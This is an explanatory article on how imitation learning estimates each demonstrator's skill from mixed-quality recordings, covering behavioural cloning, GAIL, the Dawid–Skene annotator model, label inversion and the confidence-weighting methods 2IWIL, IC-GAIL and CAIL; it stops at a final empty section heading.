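# Estimating how skilled each demonstrator is when a machine learns from mixed-quality demonstrations

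## Learning by imitation from people of unequal skill

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of someone else performing it, such as steering a car, moving a robot arm by remote control or playing chess. Engineers use it where showing a task is easier than stating its goal precisely, or where trial and error would be too expensive or break something. Large collections of recordings usually come from many people of unequal skill, and the recordings are seldom labeled by skill. Some methods therefore try to infer each person's skill from the recordings and weight the data accordingly.

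*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy from one or more proficient agents, collectively called the expert. This standard definition assumes that every demonstrator is proficient, but in a crowd of volunteers some are not, and treating them all as a single expert hides important differences in skill.

### Copying choices

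At each moment a task is in some state. For a robot arm, the state consists of its joint angles and the positions of the objects on the table. The demonstrator, a person or program whose recorded behaviour serves as training data, takes an action, and a new state follows. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from recorded demonstrations. It trains a model, by supervised learning, to predict the demonstrator's action from the recorded state, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label from a photograph.

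The best-known weakness of behavioral cloning is compounding error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classic account in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A mistake takes the clone into a state the demonstrator never entered, where it has no examples to follow, so it makes more mistakes. A clone that errs with probability ε in the states its demonstrator visited can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the bound is ten mistakes per run, whereas independent errors would average a tenth of a mistake. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states it reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes this as a standard method.

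How fast the errors grow depends on the setting. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the shortfall can grow linearly rather than quadratically with the length of the task. This holds when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and the model can represent the demonstrator's policy, uses the same parameters at every step and trains on the logarithmic loss (a penalty on giving low probability to the recorded action). Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that when actions are continuous, such as motor commands, the errors of smooth, deterministic cloned policies can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. Predicting several actions at once, or using demonstrations that cover a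 wide enough range of situations, can avoid this. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that, where cloning does degrade on long tasks, a model's inability to represent the expert contributes more than a shortage of data.

All of this work measures the clone against its demonstrator, and Foster and colleagues state that the demonstrator's policy need not be optimal. So even if compounding error were eliminated, the clone would still copy the demonstrator's bad habits. According to *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019), unequal skill also makes compounding error worse, because experts and amateurs end up in very different states.

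### Copying patterns and inferring goals

Other methods look at whole courses of behaviour instead of one choice at a time. They rely on the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

Here P(s_t = s | π) is the probability of being in state s at step t, and γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. Dividing ρ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s recovers the policy, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure also matches the demonstrator's policy. The measure also depends on which states the learner reaches, so drifting away from the states the demonstrator visits counts as a mismatch.

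Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the demonstrator's goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward, a score for each state and action, and searches for the policy that collects the most of it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the demonstrator's behaviour to find a reward that would explain it, then optimises that reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Abbeel and Ng, is motivated by tasks such as driving, where it is hard to specify how to trade off the different things a driver cares about. An inferred goal can carry over to new conditions, and a program that optimises it can in principle outperform the demonstrator, which cloning is not generally meant to do. However, the method takes a good deal of computation, and many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any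 behaviour optimal. The early paper *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this problem degeneracy and proposes preferring rewards that distinguish the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that inferring a reward and then optimising it amounts to seeking a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's. Their method, GAIL, seeks such a policy directly, alternating between two steps. A classifier, the discriminator, takes state-action pairs from the learner and the demonstrator and outputs the probability D that each pair came from the learner. The learner then adjusts its policy by reinforcement learning, using −log D as the reward, which is high for pairs that resemble the demonstrator's. Training is complete when the discriminator can no longer distinguish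 the two sources. Unlike cloning, GAIL requires the learner to act in the environment. It is no more robust to poor demonstrations than cloning is. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) note in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* that if the demonstrations are not optimal, the learned policy will not be either.

### What pooling does

Suppose five people face the same choice many times, and it has one right action and one wrong one. One of them chooses rightly 95% of the time. The other four might as well toss a coin, at 50%. Each contributes the same number of recordings. The share of right choices in the pool is

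(0.95 + 4 × 0.50) / 5 = 0.59

and a clone that reproduces the frequencies in its data is right 59% of the time. A clone of the one good person would have been right 95% of the time, and her recordings were in the pool all along. Recording the same five people for another year changes nothing, since the proportion stays where it is. Tangkaratt and colleagues describe the general effect as learning a policy that averages over the decisions of all the demonstrators.

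A clone that takes the most common action in the pool can do better than the best of the five people, but only if the weaker people's errors are random. With enough recordings, random errors cancel out and the clone is right every time. But if the four weaker people have all learned the same wrong habit and choose correctly only 30% of the time, the pool is right (0.95 + 4 × 0.30) / 5 = 43% of the time, and the most common action is wrong. The method is also harder to use on real data, because a robot or driver rarely meets exactly the same state twice and there may be no repeated choices to count.

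Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, measured how much mixed-quality demonstrations hurt imitation on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Six artificial demonstrators supplied 5,000 state-action pairs each. Each demonstrator mixed good pairs from a fully trained policy with bad pairs from a version saved partway through training, and the share of good pairs ranged from 10% to 90%. GAIL reached a reward of 5660 when trained on only the good pairs, but 1387 when trained on all of them. Behavioural cloning on all the pairs reached 1342. The mean reward of the dataset was 4016, so both methods did far worse than the average of what they copied, probably because a policy that wavers between two ways of walking manages neither. All the bad pairs came from a single weak policy, so they were more uniform than the mistakes of a human crowd, and outside a simulation nobody has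 a list of which pairs are good. But the size of the gap shows how much there is to gain from telling the pairs apart.

### Why demonstrators differ

People's recordings diverge for at least four reasons, and a method that suits one can do harm under another.

Random slips are the mildest kind of demonstrator error. Wu and colleagues attribute them to limited attention and distraction, and note that even professional basketball teams lose the ball an average of 14.3 times a game. Because slips can go in any direction, they tend to cancel out in a large pool of demonstrations.

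Systematic bad habits do not average out. A driver who always brakes late produces recordings that are consistently wrong, and if enough people share the habit, most of the recordings will show it. Pan and colleagues call this structured suboptimality. They list several methods that do not handle it, including *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022), which represents a lack of skill as a drift towards random action.

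Demonstrators may also have different but equally good goals or styles. Two drivers may pass an obstacle on opposite sides without either being mistaken, but the average of their steering would run into it. Tangkaratt and colleagues distinguish *diverse* demonstrations, which are equally good, from *diverse-quality* ones, which are not. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* that people who operate robots differ in both proficiency and strategy. A method that scores people by their agreement with the majority will give a lower score to someone with an unusual style, even if they are equally skilled.

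Finally, the record may be corrupt because a sensor failed, a file paired actions with the wrong states, or someone inserted false data on purpose. Even if the demonstrator was excellent, the corrupted data is arbitrary, and no model of human error describes it.

Recording the same person repeatedly exposes slips, because they vary from one attempt to the next. Habits and styles both repeat, so telling them apart requires knowing how the attempts turned out or asking someone who can judge.

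### What a learner may have besides the actions

The easiest extra information to collect is who made each demonstration. Beliaev and colleagues use the example of chess games by players whose strength nobody has recorded. If each game is labelled with its player, the learner can estimate each player's level and give the novices' games less weight. Statisticians used much the same idea in 1979 to estimate doctors' error rates. The labels help only if one person's demonstrations have something in common.

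Judgements of quality are more informative but harder to get. They might be a small set of demonstrations known to be good, a ranking of some recordings from worse to better, or confidence scores, which estimate the probability that a recorded action or demonstration came from the optimal policy. Wu and colleagues argue that confidence scores are easy to collect because judging is easier than doing. For example, a basketball fan can rate a play that he could never make. Tangkaratt and colleagues warn that this kind of information can be scarce or noisy in practice. Both can be true, depending on the task, since a spectator can see a missed shot but would have more trouble rating a surgeon's grip.

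Access to the environment means the learner can try out its policy and see which states follow, even if it isn't told the reward. This is easy in a simulator. On a physical robot it takes time and damages equipment, and with patients or road traffic it may be unacceptable.

The methods for mixed-quality data differ mainly in the inputs they need, and a good benchmark score is of little use to someone who lacks those inputs. Beliaev and colleagues use only the demonstrators' identities. Tangkaratt and colleagues use identities and access to the environment, while Wu and colleagues use access to the environment and confidence scores for a small part of the data. Pan and colleagues use identities, access to the environment and a handful of answers from an expert, though a single answer did about as well in their tests.

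Skill can be estimated without judgements of quality only if it is identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine its value. Skill is not always identifiable. In the example of the five people, if nobody knows which action is right, the recordings show only that one person chose action A 95% of the time and the other four chose it half the time. The first person may be excellent because A is right, or dreadful because B is right. Both accounts predict the same recordings, so collecting more would not help. This ambiguity, in which swapping good and bad leaves the fit unchanged, is called label inversion. Resolving it takes something from outside the recordings, either one answer from someone who knows which action is right or an assumption, such as that people on the whole do better than chance. The assumption requires no extra data, but it leads to the wrong account if the crowd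 shares a bad habit.

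## Doctors who disagree: the Dawid–Skene model

Doctors often have to make judgements that nobody can check afterwards. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates using only the pattern of agreement and disagreement. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, reprint Dawid and Skene's data. Five anaesthetists read a standard form on each of 45 patients and rated the patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist rated everyone three times, some weeks apart, so each patient has seven ratings, 315 in total. All seven match for 16 patients, but the ratings for the others differ. Patient 36, for example, received four 3s and three 4s.

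If a statistician knew every patient's true category, she could find the doctors' error rates by counting. If she knew the error rates, she could weigh the ratings and work out the likely categories. She knows neither, so she has to estimate both together.

### The confusion matrix and the likelihood

The model describes each observer by a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities of each answer given each true category. The entry θ_j(l|k) is the probability that observer j answers l when the truth is k. A perfect observer has θ_j(k|k) = 1 for every k. The entries with l ≠ k give the probability of each kind of error. An anaesthetist who often rates true 2s as 3s has a large θ_j(3|2), but his ratings are still useful to anyone who knows about the habit. With four categories, each observer has 12 free probabilities, because the four probabilities for each true category must sum to 1.

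Let π_k be the share of patients whose true category is k, and y_ij the rating that observer j gave patient i. The likelihood, meaning the probability that the model assigns to the ratings actually observed, is

L(π, θ) = Π_i Σ_k π_k Π_j θ_j(y_ij | k)

The sum over k is needed because the true category is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it and it has to be inferred. The product inside the sum multiplies the observers' probabilities together, which assumes that their mistakes are independent once the patient's true category is fixed. Much of what follows depends on this assumption.

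### Alternating between answers and error rates

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm searches for the π and θ that maximise L. Let q_i(k) be the current estimate of the probability that patient i belongs to category k.

1. Start with a rough q, for example by giving each patient the majority rating.
2. Maximisation step: treat q as correct and count. The new θ_j(l|k) is Σ_i q_i(k)·[y_ij = l] / Σ_i q_i(k), where the bracket equals 1 if observer j answered l and 0 otherwise. The new π_k is the average of q_i(k) over patients.
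3. Expectation step: update each patient by Bayes' rule. The new q_i(k) is proportional to π_k Π_j θ_j(y_ij | k), so a reliable observer's rating moves it further than an unreliable one's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

No round can lower the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". But it can stop at a local maximum, a solution with a higher likelihood than those near it but not the highest overall.

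The difficulty appears in Dawid and Skene's own data, where the algorithm put patient 36 in category 4 with probability 1.00, although four of the seven ratings were 3s. Dawid and Skene suspected trouble with convergence. Swartz and colleagues refitted the data with a weak prior, a mild assumption about the error rates made in advance, and got a 96% probability for category 3. Under another prior, the figure fell to 60%. The model has 63 free parameters for 315 ratings, so it is unsurprising that the answer for a disputed patient depends on such choices.

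### Three observers and no answer key

A simpler version can be solved by hand. Suppose the question is yes or no, the true answer is yes in half the cases, and each observer is as accurate on yes cases as on no cases. Three observers judge a long series of cases. Observers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%.

Two observers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, that happens with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Now rescale so that chance performance is zero, with c = 2 × agreement − 1 and e = 2 × accuracy − 1. The expression becomes c₁₂ = e₁e₂. The three agreement rates give c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24, and multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves one observer:

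e₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So e₁ = 0.8, and observer 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which uses no true answers, gives e₂ = 0.6 and e₃ = 0.4, so observers 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time.

EM reaches the same figures more slowly. The starting accuracies below are the rates at which each observer agrees with the majority. They overstate the accuracy of the weaker two because each observer's own vote counts toward the majority.

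| Estimated accuracy | Observer 1 | Observer 2 | Observer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| After one round | 87.8% | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| After two rounds | 87.9% | 81.7% | 71.0% |
| Final value | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Observers 1 and 2 alone give one equation, e₁e₂ = 0.48, for two unknowns. Accuracies of 90% and 80% satisfy it, but so do 100% and 74%, or 84.6% for both. More cases would only make the estimate of 0.48 more precise. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count the unknowns for yes/no judgements when each observer may have different error rates on true-yes and true-no cases and the share of true yeses is unknown. Two observers give three independent frequencies for estimating five unknowns, while three observers give seven frequencies for seven unknowns.

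Even with three observers, the sign of each e is undetermined. Since e₁² = 0.64, e₁ may be 0.8 or −0.8, and reversing all three signs leaves every product unchanged. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit the record as well as 90%, 80% and 70% if every inferred true answer is also switched between yes and no. This is label inversion again, and it has more versions when there are more categories. Swartz and colleagues note that any reordering of the categories gives the same likelihood, so a four-point scale has 24 equally good solutions.

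### Shared errors pass for skill

Now suppose that observers 1 and 2 trained under the same teacher and learned to miss the same cases. Their accuracies are still 90% and 80%, but they are both wrong on 7% of cases, where independence would give 2%. Their agreement rises from 74% to 84%. Observer 3 behaves as before, and so do the other two agreement rates. With c₁₂ = 0.68, the formulas give

e₁² = 0.68 × 0.32 / 0.24 ≈ 0.907
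e₂² = 0.68 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.51
e₃² = 0.32 × 0.24 / 0.68 ≈ 0.113

The estimated accuracies become 97.6%, 85.7% and 66.8%. The first two observers' estimates rise because they share some mistakes, and the third's falls because that observer doesn't make them. This distorts confidence more than the ranking. When observers 1 and 2 outvote observer 3, the estimates imply that the pair is right 99.2% of the time, but the true figure is 82.5%. The error can't be detected from the data, because the wrong accuracies reproduce all three agreement rates exactly.

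Walter and Irwig describe this danger and report a case where it may have occurred. Three experienced readers examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lung lining. The model estimated that reader 2 missed 36% of true cases, compared with 24% and 25% for readers 1 and 3, and raised more false alarms. Walter and Irwig suggest that reader 2 may be less accurate or apply different criteria, or that readers 1 and 3 may share errors. The miss rates have standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, so even the ranking of the readers by miss rate is doubtful.

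A fourth observer helps a little. It brings the frequencies to 15 and the unknowns to only nine, which leaves six extra frequencies for testing whether the independence assumption fits. Walter and Irwig caution that this test may have little power to detect a violation, and that a bad fit can have other causes. Adding observers also doesn't make their errors independent if they all had the same training.

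### When the error rates are identifiable

For a long time, people used the EM algorithm without a proof that the data determine the error rates it estimates. The three-observer formula covers only the simplest case. For the general model, the published conditions under which the data determine the error rates fall into roughly three groups.

Some of these assumptions concern the direction of the labels. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual ones for yes/no questions: every worker's accuracy is at least one half, the average accuracy is at least one half, or one particular worker's accuracy is at least one half. For more than two categories, Swartz and colleagues require each observer to be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Fitting software can build in a softer version. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy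 models*, in the guide to the statistical language Stan, suggests priors that favour annotators (people who label data) who do better than chance.

Others concern how much the annotators' work overlaps. In *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) proved that agreement between pairs is enough to recover the confusion matrices, up to a reordering of the categories. For each category, some annotator must almost never use its label for anything else. Each annotator must also share enough items with such people, and no category's pattern of answers may be a blend of the others'. Nobody has to label every item. Since the organiser doesn't know who these reliable annotators are, they suggest assigning the work so that every pair of annotators has some items in common.

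The remaining conditions come from spectral methods, which extract the parameters from averages using matrix and tensor algebra rather than step-by-step search. In *Spectral Methods Meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016) divide the workers into three groups and treat each group as one of the three observers. They record how often each combination of the groups' averaged answers occurs, and decompose the resulting three-way table into one component per true category. They use these components to estimate each worker's confusion matrix, then run EM. They assume that every category occurs, that every worker labels a reasonable share of the items, and that each group's average confusion matrix is invertible, which again means that no category looks like a blend of the others. Averaged over each group, the right answer must be more likely than any given wrong one, though this need not hold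 for every worker. Enough workers must also be able to tell each pair of categories apart. Given enough workers and items, a single round of EM then labels every item correctly with high probability.

When each worker has a single accuracy, their method starts from the same square root as in the three-observer example. For each worker, it picks the two others whose agreement with each other is furthest from chance, which avoids dividing by a number close to zero. If the average estimated accuracy is below chance, it flips all the estimates.

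Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on five sets of crowdsourced labels. On 108 pictures of birds, it got 10.1% of the labels wrong, against 24.1% for majority voting. The gain was smaller on judgements of document quality, where the error rates were 29.8% and 34.9%. Plain EM, started from a majority vote, came within about one percentage point of the spectral version on all five sets, so the spectral version's theoretical guarantee made little difference in practice. Some rival methods with simpler assumptions did worse, and one got 39.8% of the labels wrong on a language task where majority voting got 10.3% wrong. The proofs for all of these methods assume independent errors, an assumption that doctors who trained together violate.

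### Extensions that imitation methods borrowed

With two categories, a confusion matrix reduces to two numbers. Sensitivity, α, is the chance of saying yes when the truth is yes, and specificity, β, is the chance of saying no when the truth is no. This is the two-coin model, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that it is the Dawid–Skene model for yes/no questions. In *Learning From Crowds* (2010), Raykar, Yu and colleagues extended the approach by training a classifier at the same time as estimating the error rates. They wanted a program that detects cancer in medical images, trained on the opinions of several radiologists. The expectation step combines the radiologists' votes with the classifier's prediction from the image, and the maximisation step uses the resulting probabilities to update the radiologists' error rates and retrain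 the classifier.

They also worked out how much each vote counts. In the log-odds that the answer is yes, observer j's vote has the weight

logit(α_j) + logit(β_j), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If α and β both equal each observer's accuracy, the three observers above have weights of 4.39, 2.77 and 1.69, so observers 2 and 3 together only just outvote observer 1. Someone who says yes at the same rate whatever the truth has α = 1 − β, which gives a weight of zero. Someone who is reliably wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts in reverse. Raykar and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is false for their radiologists, since almost all of them recognise an advanced cancer.

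That concession suggests a repair. Some cases are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone, and either sort produces agreement that the basic model credits to the observers. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, therefore gave each image a difficulty of its own. In their model the probability that labeller i is right about image j is

1 / (1 + e^(−a_i b_j))

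where a_i is the labeller's ability and b_j is the easiness of the image. A labeller with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an image with b = 1 and 62% of the time on one with b = 0.25. As b approaches zero everybody is guessing, and an error there costs a labeller little. A negative ability describes a labeller who gives wrong answers on purpose. This repair removes the correlation that comes from difficulty, but it does nothing about a shared habit of error, since every labeller with positive ability is still right more often than not. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) goes further and also models how well each item separates good raters from bad ones and how easily a rater could guess it.

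Ability may not be a single number either. *Modeling annotator expertise* (2010) lets an annotator's reliability depend on the item. Welinder and colleagues, also in 2010, modeled each image as a point in a space of hidden qualities. They gave each annotator a set of weights on those qualities (expertise), a threshold for saying yes (bias) and an amount of random noise (competence). Two equally careful birdwatchers may therefore disagree because one looks at the beak and the other at the plumage. Beliaev and colleagues later adapted this design so that a demonstrator's skill varies with the state.

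Each addition to the model brings more unknowns. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), it is unclear whether models with item difficulty and annotator ability are identifiable. A better fit therefore doesn't prove that the estimated skills are correct.

### From labels to demonstrations

All these models assume that several people answer the same question. Beliaev and colleagues list three ways in which demonstrations differ.

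Two teleoperators (people who control a robot remotely) seldom visit the same states, so there may be no shared cases for calculating the agreement rate c₁₂. A learner has to assume instead that similar states call for similar actions, and a model of the policy serves the same role as Raykar's classifier does for images. If the policy model wrongly treats two situations as alike, the difference between them can distort a demonstrator's skill estimate.

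A demonstrator's actions also affect the situations that follow. A radiologist's mistake on one X-ray does not change the next X-ray, but a driver who brakes late faces a harder situation a second later. Poor drivers therefore supply most of the recordings of skids, and there may be no good drivers in those situations to outvote them. Tangkaratt and colleagues describe a direct extension of the two-coin model to actions but set it aside because it suffers from compounding error.

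Finally, several actions may be correct, while the Dawid–Skene model allows only one true answer per case. Suppose the two faultless drivers from earlier pass an obstacle on opposite sides, one always on the left and the other always on the right. They never agree, so c₁₂ = −1, and the model's only solution is that one driver is always correct and the other always wrong. If a third driver also always passes on the left, the two on the left agree perfectly, and the assumption that most people do better than chance gives the driver on the right an accuracy of zero. If the original two each choose a side at random instead, they agree half the time, so c₁₂ = 0 and the model puts at least one of them at chance level.

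## Weighting demonstrations by confidence: from 2IWIL to CAIL

When demonstrators face too few of the same situations for a learner to compare their choices, it can collect outside judgements on a small part of the data and use them to estimate the quality of the rest. Confidence scores are the most direct form of such judgement, and Wu and colleagues showed how to turn them into weights. Later methods use evidence that is easier to obtain, such as a ranking of a few recordings or the output of a classifier that training already produces.

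### From scores to weights

Write x for a state-action pair. Wu and colleagues describe the pool of demonstrations as a mixture:

p(x) = α·p_opt(x) + (1 − α)·p_non(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that a pair taken at random from the pool is x. The other two terms are the same probability for pairs from the optimal policy, p_opt(x), and for pairs from everyone else, p_non(x). The number α is the share of the pool that came from the optimal policy. The confidence score r(x) is the probability that a pair came from the optimal policy, given that it is x. By Bayes' rule,

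p_opt(x) = r(x)·p(x) / α

The learner's goal is to imitate p_opt, but it has only pairs sampled from p. Weighting each pair by r(x)/α makes the pool behave like a sample from the optimal policy. The learner does not need to be given α, because α is the average score.

Suppose the pool contains two pairs in equal numbers, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Weighting raises the first pair's share of the pool from 50% to 90% and lowers the second's to 10%.

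The score is the probability that a pair came from optimal play, which a rater can easily confuse with how good the pair is. Suppose a pair is four times as common in optimal play as elsewhere. If half the pool is optimal, its score should be 0.8. If only a tenth is, the score should be 0.31, although the action is as good as before. A routine step that everybody performs alike should score exactly α, the optimal fraction of the pool, however well they perform it. A rater who judged only the quality of the action would score that step much higher, and the learner would then put too much weight on the parts of the task that everyone finds easy.

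If one biased rater scores everything and halves every score, α halves too and the weights stay the same. But Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, point out that a cautious rater may give a demonstration a lower score than an optimistic one would. Suppose a rater who halves her scores splits the work with an accurate colleague, and each sees as many 0.9 pairs as 0.1 pairs. The average score is 0.375, so a 0.9 pair weighs 2.4 if the colleague scored it and 1.2 if the biased rater did.

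A rater's taste distorts the weights even when one person does all the scoring. Suppose the rater gives 0.9 to passing an obstacle on the left and 0.3 to passing it on the right, when the two are equally good and equally common. The weights are then 1.5 and 0.5, and the learner will pass on the left three times out of four.

### 2IWIL and IC-GAIL

Each score costs a rater's time, so Wu and colleagues assume that most pairs have none. Their method 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning) begins by training a classifier to predict the missing scores. A pair with a score of 0.9 counts as 0.9 of an optimal example and 0.1 of a non-optimal one. If ℓ₊ is the classifier's penalty on the pair when the right answer is "optimal" and ℓ₋ its penalty when the right answer is "non-optimal", the pair contributes

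r·ℓ₊ + (1 − r)·ℓ₋ = r·(ℓ₊ − ℓ₋) + ℓ₋

The last term does not contain r, so pairs without scores can help estimate it, which makes the total less noisy. The second step is GAIL, except that the discriminator's training loss weights each demonstrated pair by r/α, where r is the rater's score if there is one and the classifier's prediction otherwise.

Any mistake the classifier makes carries over into the imitation. IC-GAIL (GAIL with imperfect demonstrations and confidence) skips the prediction step. It leaves the demonstrations as they are and contaminates the learner's side of the comparison to match. If p_θ is the distribution of the learner's own pairs, the method builds the mixture

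p′(x) = α·p_θ(x) + (1 − α)·p_non(x)

and trains the learner until the discriminator cannot distinguish p′ from p. Since the non-optimal parts are the same, the two match only when p_θ equals p_opt. The scored pairs, weighted by 1 − r, supply the non-optimal ingredient.

In 2IWIL, α only rescales the weights. In IC-GAIL, a small α leaves the learner's behaviour with little effect on the mixture, so its reward hardly varies and it learns slowly. Wu and colleagues therefore set the learner's share to 0.7 in all their experiments, although the optimal policy had supplied only about a third of the pairs. In principle, this gives the learner the wrong target, because a mixture of 70% learner and 30% non-optimal pairs matches such a pool when the learner is about 48% optimal and 52% non-optimal. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the bias, but report that IC-GAIL still came close to the optimal policy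 in four tasks.

For each simulated robot in their experiments, Wu and colleagues trained an optimal policy, kept two versions from earlier in training and took equal numbers of pairs from all three. A classifier trained beforehand on the demonstrations, standing in for human raters, scored a random 20% of the pairs. Both methods beat ordinary GAIL on the same data by a wide margin. To test the weighting alone, Wu and colleagues also ran GAIL on only the scored pairs, with and without weights. The weighted version did better in every task, but there was too little data to reach the optimal policy. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, it reached only 0.2 on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the optimal one gets 1.

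Wu and colleagues report that IC-GAIL learns more slowly than 2IWIL but ends up with a better policy. 2IWIL therefore suits tasks where many trial runs are impractical.

They also added random noise to the scores for the Ant robot. Both methods held up well, and they conclude that the methods should tolerate human raters who make mistakes. The test supports this only for random mistakes, because it did not include errors that push every score the same way, such as those caused by a rater's severity or preference for a style.

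### CAIL: learning the weights from a ranking

Zhang and colleagues replace the scores with a ranking of a few whole recordings. A ranking is easier to get, because the rater only has to say which recording is better, not by how much. If each comparison comes from one person, a ranking also removes the problem of severe and lenient raters, since a rater who halves every score leaves the order unchanged. A rater's preference for one style is still a problem, because it changes the order.

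Zhang and colleagues' method, CAIL (confidence-aware imitation learning), gives every state-action pair a weight w and adjusts the weights during training. It uses two losses, or measures of error. The inner loss measures how badly the learner imitates the weighted demonstrations. It comes from AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), a relative of GAIL whose discriminator contains an estimate of the reward. The outer loss adds up that estimated reward along each ranked recording and imposes a penalty whenever the totals put two recordings in the wrong order.

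The outer loss does not contain the weights. They influence it only through the model's parameters θ, so the method first has to find out how a change of weights would change the model. Each round has three steps, with step sizes μ and η:

1. Pseudo-update: take a trial step on the inner loss with the current weights, θ′ = θ − μ·∇_θ L_in(θ, w). This step serves only to connect θ′ to w, and the model itself does not change.
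2. Update the weights so that the trial model would agree better with the ranking: w ← w − η·∇_w L_out(θ′).
3. Go back to the original θ and take the real step with the new weights: θ ← θ − μ·∇_θ L_in(θ, w).

To see the effect of step 2, suppose a model has a single parameter, the outer loss has slope 2 in that parameter, and μ is 0.1. For a demonstrated pair whose imitation loss has slope 1, the derivative of the outer loss with respect to the pair's weight is −0.1 × 2 × 1 = −0.2, so its weight goes up. For a pair with slope −0.5, the derivative is +0.1, so its weight goes down. A pair gains weight when imitating it moves the model toward better agreement with the ranking.

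Ideally, steps 1 and 3 would each run until the model stopped changing, but that would put one long optimisation inside another. Zhang and colleagues instead take a single optimisation step each time.

CAIL's outer loss provably never rises from one round to the next if it is smooth, the learning rate is small enough, and the gradients of the two losses point in broadly the same direction at every step. With further bounds on the gradients, the squared size of the outer loss's gradient with respect to the weights shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. If the outer loss is also convex in the weights, meaning that any local minimum is a global one, the weights approach their best values.

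Common losses meet the smoothness conditions. The condition on direction is harder to meet, because imitating the weighted data must also improve agreement with the ranking, and whether it does depends on the data. "Best" here means best at reproducing the ranking, so if the person who ranked the recordings preferred fast driving to careful driving, the theorem guarantees weights that favour fast driving.

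Zhang and colleagues tested CAIL on two standard simulations (Reacher, in which an arm has to reach a point, and Ant), on a simulated Panda robot arm and on a real UR5e arm. For Reacher and Ant, they took equal shares of data from five policies, which ranged from worse than random to optimal. The Panda and UR5e arms had to pick up a bottle, carry it around an obstacle and set it on a platform. For these tasks, the researchers scripted demonstrations ranging from near-perfect paths to collisions. Only 5% of the demonstrations had ranks, which on Reacher meant ten out of 200.

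CAIL had the highest average return in every case. For each case, the table lists the next-best method and the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if CAIL were no better.

| Task | Closest rival | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | T-REX | 0.000005 |
| Ant | 2IWIL | 0.14 |
| Ant, without optimal demonstrations | 2IWIL | 0.007 |
| Simulated Panda arm | 2IWIL | 0.097 |
| Real UR5e arm | AIRL | 0.021 |

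T-REX learns a reward from ranked recordings and then optimises it. Two of the five gaps could easily be chance. The comparison also puts 2IWIL at a disadvantage, because 2IWIL needs scores and Zhang and colleagues made them by spacing the ranked recordings evenly between 0 and 1. If three recordings earned 100, 95 and 10 points, even spacing would rate the second halfway between the other two, although it is nearly as good as the first. The test without optimal demonstrations is more interesting, because it shows that a ranking can help even when no demonstrator is an expert. In that test, unweighted AIRL improved at first and then fell back to the average of its demonstrations.

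### Weights without a rater

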